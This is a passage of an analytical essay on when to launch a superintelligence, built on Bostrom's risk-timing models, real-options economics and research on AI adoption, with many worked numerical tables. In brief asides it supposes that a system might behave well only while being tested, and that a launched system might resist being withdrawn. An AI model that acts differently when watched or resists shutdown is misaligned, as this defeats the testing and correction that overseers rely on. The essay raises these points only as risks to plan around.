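| None | Now | Now | Now | Now | Now |
| 1% | Now | Now | Now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |
| 99% | 5.9 months | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

(The 31.4 corrects a misprint in Bostrom's table, which a reader on LessWrong found by recomputing it.)

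Most of the delays are shorter than ten years. The longest ones come from high starting risks and fairly slow progress, while very slow and very fast progress both favour an early launch. In the 50 per cent column, if the risk falls by 1 per cent a year, the first year of work raises the chance of a safe launch only from 50 to 50.5 per cent, while 2.5 per cent of people die waiting. If the risk falls by 10 per cent, the chance rises to 55 per cent, which is easily enough to justify the wait. If it falls by 99 per cent, a year of work leaves a risk of half a per cent, so another year could remove very little more.

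Faster progress lowers the risk at which to launch, from 69 per cent when progress is 1 per cent a year to 3.4 per cent when it is 50 per cent a year.

Discounting the future usually lengthens the delay, because it reduces the value of the extra centuries. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth a year justifies waiting 2.6 years instead of eight months. But if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, people who discount the future also want to start enjoying it sooner, which can reverse the effect. In Bostrom's tables, for a 50 per cent risk that falls by a tenth a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 per cent lengthens the delay from 10.4 to 12.5 years if life would be no better than now. If life would be twice as good, the same change shortens the delay from 7.7 to 5.7 years.

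Even an unlimited improvement in life would not justify launching immediately at every risk, because the greater the improvement, the more it matters to reach it. As the improvement grows, the risk at which to launch approaches (m₀ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ + k), where ρ is the discount rate. This is Binder's rule with the discount rate added to the hazard. At a discount rate of 3 per cent and progress of a tenth a year, it comes to 34 per cent, so anyone facing a 50 per cent risk should still wait.

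In the version of the model where extra years of life have diminishing value, Bostrom also reports the risk that remains on the best launch date. If progress is 10 per cent a year, a starting risk of 20 per cent falls to 17.9 per cent, and a starting risk of 99 per cent falls to 21.6 per cent. The delay brings very different starting risks to nearly the same level, but still leaves about a one-in-five chance that everyone dies.

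### Hurrying to the harbour

So far, we have assumed that people could launch at any time and that the risk fell at a steady rate. But nobody can launch a superintelligence yet, and Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest soon after someone can. Until then, researchers have to work with theories and weaker systems. Once the system exists, they can run it in confinement, look for ways it fails, and use its abilities to help with the research. Bostrom calls this period of fast progress a "safety windfall". Progress then slows because people solve the easiest problems first.

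He divides the development of a launch-ready system and the pause after it into phases. The schedule below is for a system that is ready today and has a starting risk of 50 per cent.

| Phase after the system is ready | Length | Yearly fall in the risk | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast progress | 3.6 months | 70% | 35% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 26% |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% | 20% |
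| Very slow progress | No end | 2% | – |

Nearly half the risk disappears in the first 16 months, while the next five years remove only another six percentage points. The best pause often ends exactly when the risk starts to fall more slowly. It lasts 3.6 months if the starting risk is 5 per cent, 1.3 years if it is 20 or 50 per cent, and 6.3 years if it is 80 per cent or more. These figures assume a 3 per cent discount rate, diminishing value of extra years, and a life twice as good after the launch.

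Bostrom then lets the decision-maker also shorten the first phase, which is the time before a launch-ready system exists. Suppose that such a system would normally take ten years to build, and that the risk, now 50 per cent, would fall by 5 per cent a year during that time. The best plan is to build the system at once and then pause for 1.3 years. He sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

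With the schedule above, the risk at launch would be 26 per cent, compared with about 16 per cent if people took the usual ten years and then made the same pause. The faster plan therefore adds about ten percentage points to the chance that everyone dies, but the launch comes ten years sooner. At present death rates, about 22 per cent of people now alive would die in those ten years. For someone who cares mainly about future generations, the faster plan would usually be worse.

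Bostrom gives sensible reasons why safety research might speed up once the real system exists, but the rates are assumptions. His model also assumes the windfall is the same size however quickly people reach it. If rushing left researchers with fewer ideas ready to try on the real system, the windfall would be smaller. And the advice doesn't apply to the very highest starting risks. At 99 per cent, the best plan in the same scenario is to take the full ten years and then pause for almost nine months more.

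### Two meanings of "safety is very hard"

People often argue for delay by saying that superintelligence is very hard to make safe. This can mean that the system is dangerous now but people could fix it with enough time, which is a reason to wait. It can also mean that the system is dangerous and will stay that way. In that case, waiting helps only if useful news is coming. Otherwise the choice is between launching now and never launching, and it depends on whether the risk is above the break-even level.

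Bostrom's results for a starting risk of 50 per cent show how much depends on which meaning is right:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best plan without discounting | Best plan at a 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Wait 29.1 years |
| 10% | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 11.3 years |
| 50% | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 3.9 years |

Two people can therefore agree that the risk is 50 per cent and will never fall, yet one will want to launch today and the other never. Both should agree that a ten-year pause for safety research would be pointless. Anyone who wants such a pause needs some reason to think the research will reduce the risk, such as a record of earlier problems that research has solved.

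What people learn about the rate of progress also matters. Suppose they expect the risk to fall by 10 per cent a year and plan to wait nine years, then discover that they can reduce it by at most 1 per cent a year. Without discounting, they should launch at once. The discovery is unwelcome, but in the principle's sense it is good news. At a 3 per cent discount rate, the same discovery would lengthen the wait from 11 years to 29, so how discouraging a finding is doesn't show whether it favours delay.

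### Testing a system that is getting safer

In the models above, Bostrom treats the risk as known. In his model of testing, people know how fast the risk is falling but not where it started. They consider seven starting levels equally likely: 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 and 99 per cent, which average 50 per cent. Safety work follows the same phases as before, and people run a new test each time it has lowered the risk by a fifth since the last one. If the true risk is 30 per cent at the time of a test, the system has a 30 per cent chance of failing it.

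The first test comes about two months after the system is ready. By then, progress has lowered every possible risk by a fifth, and the average risk is 40 per cent. People learn about which kind of system they have only from the test. After each result, they multiply the probability of each risk level by the chance of that result at that level, then rescale the probabilities to add up to one. A pass lowers the average risk from 40 to 24 per cent, and a failure raises it to 64 per cent.

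Bostrom notes that the tests can't reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one, and are better at picking out systems that are clearly terrible. On the schedule in the phase table, three tests take place in the first 20 months, and then more than four years pass before the next. In the model, a system fails tests as often as it would cause a catastrophe, so the model leaves out systems that behave well only during testing.

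Bostrom finds the best policy for responding to the test results by working backwards from a final date in steps of 0.05 years, as Bernanke did for his investor. For comparison, he also finds the best fixed pause for a decision-maker who considers the same seven possibilities but gets no test results.

With a system that is ready today, the best fixed pause is 3.9 years, whatever the true risk. With tests, the average delay depends on the true risk:

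| True starting risk | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average delay with tests (years) | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 7.3 | 8.6 | 8.9 |

A safe system tends to pass its tests, which brings its launch forward by more than two years, but a dangerous one tends to fail, and people hold it back while engineers work on it. Bostrom's graph of launch dates shows the same pattern. In each scenario, the launches without tests all fall on one date, and those with tests are spread out before and after it.

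Testing can make the average launch earlier or later:

| Scenario | Average delay without tests | With tests | Average risk at launch without tests | With tests | Gain in expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready now, later progress 5% a year | 3.90 years | 5.05 years | 22.9% | 20.6% | 3.58% |
| Ready now, later progress 10% a year | 6.30 years | 4.23 years | 15.4% | 16.9% | 2.95% |
| Ready in 5 years, progress 10% a year | 1.50 years | 3.03 years | 15.1% | 11.5% | 1.71% |
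| Ready in 20 years, progress 10% a year | 0.30 years | 0.25 years | 4.2% | 4.2% | 0.06% |

Most of the safety gain comes from progress, which in the first row lowers the average risk from 50 to 22.9 per cent without any tests. Testing lowers it by another 2.3 points, but waiting 1.15 years longer without tests would have achieved more than half of that. Testing helps mainly by reserving the long delays for the systems that need them. In the second row, testing slightly raises the average risk at launch, but people are better off because they no longer hold back safe systems for six years.

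Some of the details in Bostrom's paper don't fit together. Appendix G places the seven possible risks at the moment the system is ready, but the risks he reports for the case without tests fit only if the seven apply today, before the years of development. The value of a fixed pause also depends only on the average risk, so the best fixed pause in the first row should be 1.3 years, not 3.9, because he found 1.3 for a known risk of 50 per cent. He may have used different settings for the two models. The direction of the effects is more reliable than their exact size.

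He thinks the gains in utility look small mainly because his tests are few and weak, and adds that researchers might also learn from real tests what to work on. The gains also depend on whether the people in charge will act on the results.

### Objections from Bostrom's readers

In Bostrom's basic model, people launch when the risk falls to a fixed level, so the launch gets closer as they wait. With a 50 per cent risk that falls by a tenth a year, the remaining wait is 9.4 years today and will be 8.4 a year from now. One reader on LessWrong suspected that a model based only on the interests of living people would postpone the launch forever, because if a three-year delay is best today, it will also be best next year for the people alive then. This would be a problem if the risk stayed the same.

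A more serious complaint was that he had worked out eight scenarios for safety research but never estimated how likely medicine is to extend life without superintelligence. He does consider how longer lives would affect the best time to launch. Suppose a system is ready today and carries a 50 per cent risk. If the death rate fell immediately to the level he expects after a successful launch, the best pause would lengthen from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 at a discount rate of 1.5 per cent. In his basic model without discounting, where the risk falls by a tenth a year, a 90 per cent cut in the death rate would lengthen the wait from nine years to about 32.

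Another reader defended Bostrom by pointing to this part of the paper. The critic replied that Bostrom had admitted a breakthrough could greatly change his conclusions but had not asked how probable one was. That is a fair criticism, since a good chance of such a treatment within twenty years would already make waiting less harmful. Bostrom agreed that advances in longevity medicine would justify a later launch, but apologised for having "nothing numerical" to offer. He said that technical progress had been slow so far and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he saw as another reason to make any pause as late as possible.

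Other readers raised cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. If it works, someone who dies during the delay may still benefit from the launch, so there is much less reason to hurry. Bostrom thinks there is a reasonable chance that present methods already preserve people well enough. But hardly anyone uses them, and he expects the social obstacles to remain formidable.

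One reader rebuilt Bostrom's first timing model to test how much its short delays depend on pure self-interest, assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year, the delay grows from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to about 1,008, while the risk at launch falls from about 19 to 6 per cent. Life expectancy changes so slowly around the launch date that maximises it that even modest concern for later generations turns months of delay into years.

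## When is it good news that justifies waiting?

In most of the examples so far, launching initially looked better than never launching, and bad news mattered because it might reverse that judgement. Many people who worry about superintelligence instead think that, on present evidence, a launch would be a mistake. Their alternative to waiting is never launching, so more bad news would not change their decision.

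Suppose again that success is worth +1 and catastrophe −1, but that the estimated risk is now 60 per cent. W is then −0.20. News will either lower the estimate to 15 per cent, with probability 0.4, or raise it to 90 per cent, with probability 0.6. After the good news W is 0.70, and the decision-maker launches. After the bad news W is −0.80, and the decision-maker does not launch, as would have been the case without any news. Waiting is therefore worth 0.4 × 0.70, or 0.28.

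The general expression is E[max(W, 0)], which counts only the cases where W is positive. This gives a good news principle that parallels Bernanke's bad news principle. When a launch looks unwise, the gain from keeping the choice open depends only on the good news that might arrive. If bad news raised the estimate to either 80 or 100 per cent, with probability 0.3 each, waiting would still be worth 0.28. If good news lowered the estimate to 5 per cent instead of 15 (and bad news raised it to about 97, to keep the average at 60), waiting would be worth 0.36.

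A small chance of a very large benefit now counts in full towards the value of research. In Bostrom's model of life expectancy, a launch at a 40 per cent risk loses 4 expected years if success would raise average remaining life from 40 years to 60. Suppose that the 60 is an average of a 1 per cent chance of 1,400 years and a 99 per cent chance of about 46. Research that could settle which figure is right would be worth 8 expected years, because it would have a 1 per cent chance of leading to a launch that gains 800. Yet the research would almost certainly confirm that people should not launch.

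Slow evidence is also less of a problem for someone who would otherwise never launch. Such a person doesn't suffer f, the loss from delay in each period that falls on someone who would otherwise launch today, because they were not going to get the benefits anyway. If the news in the 60 per cent example took ten years to arrive, fewer people might live to gain from it, but waiting would still be better than giving up. They only have to consider the resources needed to obtain the evidence and keep a launch possible.

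### One option value for optimists and pessimists

Both principles describe the same option value. Whatever W turns out to be,

max(W, 0) = W + max(−W, 0).

If W is positive, the last term is zero and both sides equal W. If W is negative, the last term cancels it and both sides are zero. Averaging over the possible news gives

E[max(W, 0)] = E[W] + E[max(−W, 0)],

which in the example is 0.28 = −0.20 + 0.48. The 0.48 is the 0.6 probability of bad news times the 0.80 that a launch would then lose.

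Leaving f aside, waiting is better than launching now by 0.48, all of it from bad news, and better than never launching by 0.28, all of it from good news. Bernanke's principle still holds at a risk of 60 per cent, but it compares waiting with launching now, which nobody should choose at that risk. The option value is the gain from waiting over the better of the two immediate plans, so it comes from bad news when W is positive today and from good news when W is negative.

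People who disagree about launching can therefore want the same evidence. The news in the example could come from a test that 85 per cent of safe systems pass but only 10 per cent of dangerous ones do. The table shows the value of this test to people with different initial estimates of the risk.

| Estimated risk | Best plan without the test | Risk after a pass | Risk after a failure | Option value |
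|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Launch | 1% | 40% | 0 |
| 20% | Launch | 3% | 60% | 0.06 |
| 50% | Either | 11% | 86% | 0.375 |
| 60% | Never launch | 15% | 90% | 0.28 |
| 80% | Never launch | 32% | 96% | 0.09 |
| 90% | Never launch | 51% | 98% | 0 |

Someone who puts the risk at 20 per cent values the test because a failure would stop them from launching, while someone at 80 per cent values it because a pass would lead them to launch. At 10 or 90 per cent, a single test of this quality can't change the decision. The test is worth most to people near the break-even risk, who are least sure whether to launch. But the optimist at 20 per cent still has to weigh the loss from delay against the 0.06 gained from the test. If f is 0.02 a year, the optimist should wait at most three years for the result.

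Given a choice of tests, the two would choose differently. For someone at 60 per cent, a test with a one-in-ten chance of proving a system dangerous is worth nothing if the estimate otherwise falls only to 56 per cent. A test with a one-in-five chance of proving it safe is worth 0.2, even though the estimate otherwise rises to 75 per cent. Opponents of a launch who want evidence that could affect their decision should therefore look for ways to show that a system is safe. (In Bostrom's testing model too, passing tests bring a launch forward.)

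### Giving up is also an irreversible step

With no news on the way, someone at 60 per cent could equally support a temporary moratorium or a permanent ban. But a ban that nobody could repeal loses 0.28 if the news in the example is coming. Good news about the danger of launching would be bad news for those who had imposed the ban, because they would regret it.

A firm deciding whether to close a plant for good faces the same situation. Boyarchenko (2004), in *Irreversible Decisions and Record-Setting News Principles*, expresses the best rules for irreversible decisions in terms of record prices, with entry depending on record lows and exit on record highs. Exit changes one of Bernanke's premises because the irreversible step ends an income instead of starting one.

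Suppose, as before, that a machine makes one widget a year and the interest rate is 10 per cent. The machine costs 1,600, so it would break even at a constant widget price of about 145. But the price rises or falls by 10 every year, with equal odds, and never settles. A firm should decide whether to buy as if prices could fall but never recover, so that each year it would receive the lowest price reached so far. Averaged over the future, with nearer years counting for more, that price is about 18 below today's. The firm should therefore buy only when today's price is about 163 or more.

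Suppose instead that a firm already owns the machine and can sell it once for 1,600, without ever buying another. It should value the machine as if it always received the highest price reached so far, which on average is about 18 above today's. It should therefore sell only when the price falls to about 128. At 140, the machine earns less than the interest on 1,600, but the firm should still keep it because the price may recover.

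Boyarchenko and Levendorskiĭ, in *Universal Bad News Principle and Pricing of Options on Dividend-Paying Assets*, combine the good news and bad news principles. When widget prices reach a record high, the gain from selling the business reaches a record low. Buyers and sellers should therefore both judge an irreversible act by the worst its payoff may become, which makes the good news principle the bad news principle applied to giving up. Their companion paper, *Real options and the universal bad news principle*, also shows that the widget price at which a firm should enter stays above the price at which it should leave, even as the scrap value approaches what the firm originally paid.

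None of this work concerns AI. But if it carries over to AI, there should be a range of evidence that justifies neither a launch nor a permanent ban. People can be in that range even if they have a view about the present danger. Someone who puts the danger at 60 per cent, for example, is in it as long as useful news may still come.

### When a step can be undone, or costs more later

Bernanke's investor can never undo a project but can always build later at a known cost. Abel, Dixit and colleagues (1996), in *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment*, allow each condition to hold fully, partly or not at all. They find that the chance to expand later generally weakens the incentive to invest now, while the chance to sell later strengthens it.

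Dixit and Pindyck (1997), in *Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice*, argue that the reason to wait comes from being able to invest later, whereas economists usually attribute it to irreversibility. Being able to pull out later would be a reason to invest now, and irreversibility removes that reason. A firm that can neither pull out nor invest later should use the ordinary now-or-never rule, which counts both good and bad prices in full.

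In the original machine example, where the price settles next year at 300 or 100, waiting was worth 773 and buying now 600. Suppose the firm could sell the machine next year for 1,400. Buying now would then be worth 736, and the firm should still wait. If it could recover the full 1,600, buying now would be worth 827, and it should buy at once. Waiting would then be worth 55 less, which is the full cost of delay, because the refund would already protect the firm if the price fell.

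Investors can rarely recover the full cost of an investment by selling it. Dixit and Pindyck give the example of a steelmaker, who will want to sell a plant when the steel market is depressed, which is just when nobody else will pay anything near its replacement cost.

Something similar could happen with a reversible rollout of AI, though this is an inference from a point about steel. People would most want to withdraw a system after it had proved dangerous, but by then hospitals and power grids might depend on it, or the system might resist being withdrawn. The ability to withdraw a system justifies an earlier start and makes launching in stages more attractive only if withdrawal would still be possible after bad news.

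Good news affects timing when it makes a later start more expensive. Dixit and Pindyck give the examples of land, mineral reserves and licences, which other firms may use up. Suppose a high widget price attracts other buyers, so that next year the machine will cost 1,600 if the good price is 300 but 2,600 if it is 500. The firm should still wait if the good price is 300, but if it is 500, buying now is worth 1,600 and waiting only 1,318, so the firm should buy now. When the machine's price was fixed, raising the good price from 300 to 500 did not change the decision.

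In Dixit and Pindyck's model, the cost of adding capacity rises at a steady rate whether the news is good or bad. One of their examples uses an interest rate of 5 per cent and a yearly volatility in demand of 40 per cent. With these figures and no resale, their formula implies that a firm should wait until extra capacity is worth about 3.3 times its cost if that cost stays constant, but only 1.5 times if the cost rises by about 20 per cent a year.

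By analogy, suppose a careful international project to develop superintelligence becomes harder to arrange every year because more developers have to agree. Waiting to find out how well the project would work could then mean losing the chance to arrange it while fewer developers have to agree. The better the project might work, the greater that loss could be.

Most investments can be partly undone and partly postponed, so we can't tell from theory alone which kind of news matters more to firms. In *The Economic Effects of Firm-Level Uncertainty*, Fiori and Scoccianti (2021) examine more than two decades of Italian survey data on managers' expectations and find that firms respond only to uncertainty about bad outcomes. Bernanke's rule predicts this, but firms that feared bankruptcy might do the same, so the finding doesn't prove that managers are weighing the value of an option.

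### A careful route and a fast one

Bernanke's two propositions concern a single project, but there may be more than one way through a transition. Good news can matter when an investor must choose between two worthwhile projects, even if the investor would never regret investing in some form. Décamps, Mariotti and Villeneuve found that an investor choosing between the gas and nuclear plants should wait when the two are about equally attractive.

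Some illustrative numbers, worked out from Décamps and colleagues' equations, show how wide the waiting zone can be. A small plant costs 400 and makes one widget a year for ever. A large plant costs 1,000 and makes one and a half. The interest rate is 10 per cent, and the price of widgets has no trend and a yearly volatility of about 32 per cent. At a price of 120, either plant has a net value of 800, but waiting is worth about 827. The best plan depends on the price:

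| Price of widgets | Best plan |
|---|---|
| Below 80 | Wait |
| 80 to 99 | Build the small plant |
| 99 to 142 | Wait |
| Above 142 | Build the large plant |

If only one plant were available, the firm should build the large one at any price above 133 or the small one at any price above 80. So at 135 the firm waits only because it can choose between designs. A firm waiting at 120 may build after the price falls. If the price drops to 99, the large plant is too distant a prospect to keep waiting for, so the firm builds the small one.

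The same logic applies to choosing between routes to superintelligence, though Décamps and colleagues write only about investment projects. Suppose a careful route is safe but brings fewer benefits, so it is worth 0.6 for certain. A fast route would bring the full benefits but carries a risk of catastrophe, which is equally likely to be 5 or 45 per cent. The fast route is worth 0.9 at the lower risk and 0.1 at the higher, which averages 0.5, so the careful route looks better today.

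Both routes are better than never launching, whatever the news about the fast one. Yet waiting for that news is worth 0.75 (half of 0.9 plus half of 0.6), which is 0.15 more than taking the careful route now. All of this gain comes from the possibility of good news about the fast route. If good news put that route's risk at zero instead of 5 per cent, the gain would rise to 0.20. Raising its risk after bad news from 45 to 49 per cent would not change the gain. But if the careful route were worth only 0.4, people who didn't wait would take the fast one, and the gain from waiting would come entirely from bad news about it.

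This follows from the earlier identity, with the difference in value between the routes in place of W. It also means supporters of a delay don't always need to name a finding that would rule out launching altogether. A finding that would change the route can be enough, if the change would be large enough to justify the loss from delay.

Being able to change routes later reduces the need to choose correctly at the start. In the plant example, if volatility exceeds about 37 per cent, a firm that can never switch should ignore the small plant and always wait for a price that justifies the large one. Décamps and colleagues also consider a firm that can start with the small plant and later replace it by paying the full cost of the large one. Their condition implies that, even at a volatility of 50 per cent, this firm should still build the small plant at some prices.

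This favours a careful route that lets people switch to the fast one later. In the example with two routes, if people could begin carefully and switch without loss after good news, they would get the 0.75 and also enjoy some benefits in the meantime. Switching from fast to careful would be useless after a catastrophe. Switching from careful to fast may not be possible either, since a superintelligence that people had already launched might be hard to replace.

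### Projects that take years to build

In the machine example, a firm that waits for good news can start selling as soon as the news arrives. But many projects take years to build, and a firm that waits until demand is strong may miss the first years of that demand. If the firm can also abandon a half-built project, starting early may risk only part of the cost. Bar-Ilan and Strange (1996) studied projects with both features in *Investment Lags*.

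To see why the combination matters, suppose now that the machine takes a year to build. The firm pays 400 to start and 1,200 on completion, and it can abandon the project before making the second payment. The price will settle next year, as before. A firm that starts now can sell widgets from next year, while one that waits for the news can't sell any until the year after.

| Price if it rises | Price if it falls | Start now | Wait | Gain from waiting |
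|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 | 555 | 686 | 131 |
| 500 | 100 | 1,555 | 1,595 | 40 |
| 600 | 100 | 2,055 | 2,050 | −5 |
| 300 | 50 | 555 | 686 | 131 |

The results are the opposite of those for the original machine. A higher good price now favours starting at once, because a firm that waits misses a year of sales at that price. Lowering the bad price from 100 to 50 makes no difference, because at either price the firm abandons the machine and loses only the 400 it has already paid. A wider spread of possible prices can therefore lead the firm to start sooner, even when the bad price is also lower.

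This argument can't apply to the launch itself, because no one could abandon a launch after it had killed everyone. It may apply to work done before a launch, such as building secure testing facilities, or building a system and holding it back. Bostrom's plan to build quickly and then pause has this form. If the tests go well, people get the benefits sooner, and if they go badly, people can stop.

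The argument assumes that they really can stop. A firm that had to finish the machine once it started would care about the bad price again. Lowering that price from 100 to 50 would cut the value of starting now from 509 to 259. Similarly, if a government or company had spent so much on a superintelligence that it would launch the system even if it failed its tests, starting the work would already carry much of the risk of launching.

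## What if the evidence comes only from going ahead?

In Bernanke's model, news arrives whether or not the investor builds. But some facts about a technology may emerge only when people use it, and an investor can't learn those by waiting. Bernanke notes that uncertainty has no effect on the decision to invest if nothing is likely to reduce it soon. His example is a firm that could buy a computer system now or wait for a better and cheaper one. Whether it should wait depends partly on how much it can expect to learn soon about where the technology is heading.

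He suggests extending the model to cover learning by doing and projects that investors can partly convert. Investors could then choose between an expensive, flexible technology and a cheaper, less flexible one.

### Paying to find out

*Investments of Uncertain Cost* separates two reasons why a firm may not know what a project will cost. The work may turn out harder than expected, which the firm discovers only by doing it. The prices of labour and materials may also change, whether or not the firm has started.

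Suppose a finished project is worth 1,000. The first stage costs 200, and the rest will cost either 500 or 2,000, with equal odds. The average total is 1,450, so a firm that had to commit to the whole project would refuse. If the cost depends on how difficult the work is, which the firm can learn only by starting, it should pay for the first stage and stop if the rest will cost 2,000. Starting is worth 50 on average, while waiting is worth nothing. If the cost depends instead on next year's steel price, the firm should wait, because it can then avoid spending the 200 if the price turns out to be high. Ignoring interest, waiting is worth 150 on average.

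When the firm can learn only by starting, raising the bad cost from 2,000 to 20,000 makes no difference, since the firm would abandon the project either way. Lowering the good cost makes starting more attractive. This is the good news principle again, and the 200 is what the firm pays for the news. The principle holds here only because the firm can abandon the project after the first stage.

### A trial before the launch

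The table applies this to the usual example, in which success is worth +1, catastrophe −1, and the estimated risk is 20 per cent. The news will change that estimate to either 5 per cent (probability 0.75) or 65 per cent (probability 0.25). Having the technology one period earlier is worth 0.02. A limited, fully reversible trial brings a tenth of that benefit.

| What produces the news | Launch now | Wait, then decide | Run a trial, then decide |
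|---|---|---|---|
| The passage of time | 0.620 | 0.675 | 0.677 |
| Only a full launch | 0.620 | 0.600 | 0.602 |
| A trial or a full launch | 0.620 | 0.600 | 0.677 |

If only a full launch can provide the evidence, the evidence will come too late for anyone to use. The decision-maker should then act on the current estimate of the risk, launching at once if it is 20 per cent and never launching if it is 60 per cent. If a trial can provide the evidence, running one is better than either launching fully or waiting, because people can still act on the results.

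Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, recommend a policy of this kind. The regulator either releases an algorithm immediately or tests it in a "sandbox", a restricted setting for experiments, and then releases or withdraws it. They find that taxing the expected harm would not work as well, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe their beliefs.

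All this assumes that the trial is harmless. Suppose some of the systems that would cause a catastrophe after a launch would cause one during the trial. If the news is good, this doesn't change the outcome, because people would have launched those systems anyway. If the news is bad, they would have stopped, so a catastrophe during the trial is one they would otherwise have avoided. The probability that the news is bad and the system would cause a catastrophe if launched is 0.25 × 0.65, or about 0.16. The trial is still better than launching immediately if it would set off fewer than about 35 per cent of those catastrophes. But if a laboratory could produce the same news safely, waiting for it would be better than a trial that set off even 2 per cent of them.

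A trial may also do harm that takes time to appear. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, study experiments that can trigger a catastrophe after a random delay, with pandemics and climate change as their main applications. An earlier experiment may already have set a catastrophe in motion, and ending the experiment does not reduce that chance. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a trial has started a disaster, and half of such disasters become visible each year. After one quiet year, the chance that a disaster is on its way is still about 5 per cent, and after two it is just under 3 per cent.

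The best policy therefore depends on how far past experiments have gone and how long ago they happened. Liski and Salanié find that it can be right to stop experimenting and resume later. For an AI trial, that would mean waiting after each step for its consequences to appear, even if nothing has gone wrong so far.

### One sector at a time

Acemoglu and Lensman's condition for adopting a new technology applies separately to each sector of the economy, so it also gives the best scale of adoption at each date. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so more sectors can adopt.

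In their numerical example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20 per cent. This is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also count lesser misuses. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the sectors using the new technology will then be unable to give it up. The yearly damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year, and the planner discounts the future at 4 per cent.

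The sectors where misuse would do least damage should adopt first. Their formula gives these shares of the economy using the new technology, provided no disaster has occurred:

| Years from now | New technology improves 2.6% a year | 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | Under 1% |
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

In the slower case, nobody should adopt the technology for the first 18 years, by which time the chance of a disaster has fallen to about 9 per cent. Adoption then speeds up for much of its course, a path economists call convex. It speeds up because the expected damage in a sector is the chance of a disaster multiplied by the damage it would do there, so each time the chance halves, sectors with roughly twice the potential damage can adopt. A fall from 8 to 4 per cent therefore lets in many more sectors per percentage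 point than a fall from 16 to 8.

Adoption of the faster-improving technology starts earlier, because it soon becomes much better than the old one, but after about 20 years it falls behind adoption of the slower-improving technology. At a 4 per cent discount rate, postponing a permanent stream of output by a year loses only about 0.2 per cent of its value if output grows by 3.8 per cent a year, compared with 1.4 per cent if it grows by 2.6 per cent. Being stuck with the faster-improving technology after a disaster is also much worse, because the present value of the growing damage is 500 times its first year's amount, compared with 71 times for the slower-improving one.

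Acemoglu and Lensman find that if misuse would do less damage than the technology's output is worth, faster improvement speeds up adoption, although adoption should still be gradual. They also find that if the size of the damage is uncertain, any chance of large damage lengthens the best delay, even if the expected damage is small.

The long delays also depend on how long a disaster would take to emerge. If it would take five years on average instead of 20, full adoption in the slower case would take about 21 years instead of 43. In this model, the first sectors to adopt provide output but no information about the risk, so adopting sooner can't bring the evidence forward. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might teach people about misuse, or might increase the risk, and leave such experiments to future work.

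### Learning about harm through use

The economist Joshua Gans (2024) models this possibility in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. A planner chooses how much of the economy will use AI in each of two periods. AI brings a benefit b per unit of use. If it is harmful, it also does damage d, which is greater than b. The chance that the first period reveals an existing harm equals the share of the economy using AI in that period, so a rollout to a tenth of the economy has a one-in-ten chance of revealing it.

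Suppose b is 1, d is 2, and the planner values the second period at 90 per cent of the first. Without any learning, AI is worth using if the chance of harm is below 50 per cent. Now suppose the chance is 60 per cent, but the planner can adopt AI everywhere, see whether it does harm, and withdraw it if so. The expected loss in the first period is 0.2. In the second period, the planner has a 40 per cent chance of a benefit of 1, worth 0.36 today, and no risk of loss, because the planner will have withdrawn a harmful system. Full adoption is therefore worth 0.16, even though AI is more likely than not to be harmful.

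The answer changes if nobody can withdraw AI, or if a laboratory can look for harm without anyone using it. Gans calls the second possibility "lab learning" and identifies it with Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption. Here are the results for the same numbers, with a laboratory that finds half of all harms:

| How people learn | If AI can be withdrawn | If it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Adopt fully if the chance of harm is below 66% | Adopt fully below 34%, partly up to 54%, and not at all above that |
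| In a laboratory | Adopt now below 50%; otherwise wait for the result | Adopt now below 41%; otherwise wait for the result |

(Two of the limits in Gans's 2024 manuscript don't follow from its own payoffs. The limits here do. In the laboratory cases, waiting is worthwhile only up to 67 per cent, because above that even a clean result would not justify adoption.)

When the planner learns through use and can't withdraw AI, partial adoption is a compromise, because wider use makes harm easier to spot but leaves more of the economy stuck with it. At a 50 per cent chance of harm, the best plan is to use AI in half the economy. The chance to learn gives an optimist a reason to hold back some adoption, and it can lead a mild pessimist to adopt some AI just to find out whether it is harmful.

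*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's paper for Economic Policy, the journal that published it, says that learning through use turns the precautionary argument "on its head". That is right when people can withdraw AI, but when they can't, Gans's results still imply that an optimist should go more slowly.

The kind of learning that is realistic depends on the harm. Gans notes that laboratory checks already work for drugs and building materials, but are weaker where the effects depend on how people respond. A new social media algorithm may seem harmless in a short test but change behaviour once everyone uses it. Laboratory tests can also make a technology look worse than it is. They might show that generative AI demotivates students, without capturing the new ways of learning those students would develop over several years.

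Gans's policy advice includes ways to limit the damage, such as stronger cybersecurity or support for people who lose their jobs. In his model, such measures reduce the need to adopt the technology early to learn about its harms, because an undetected harm does less damage. In his opinion article *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he argues for more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people can find harms while they can still limit them.

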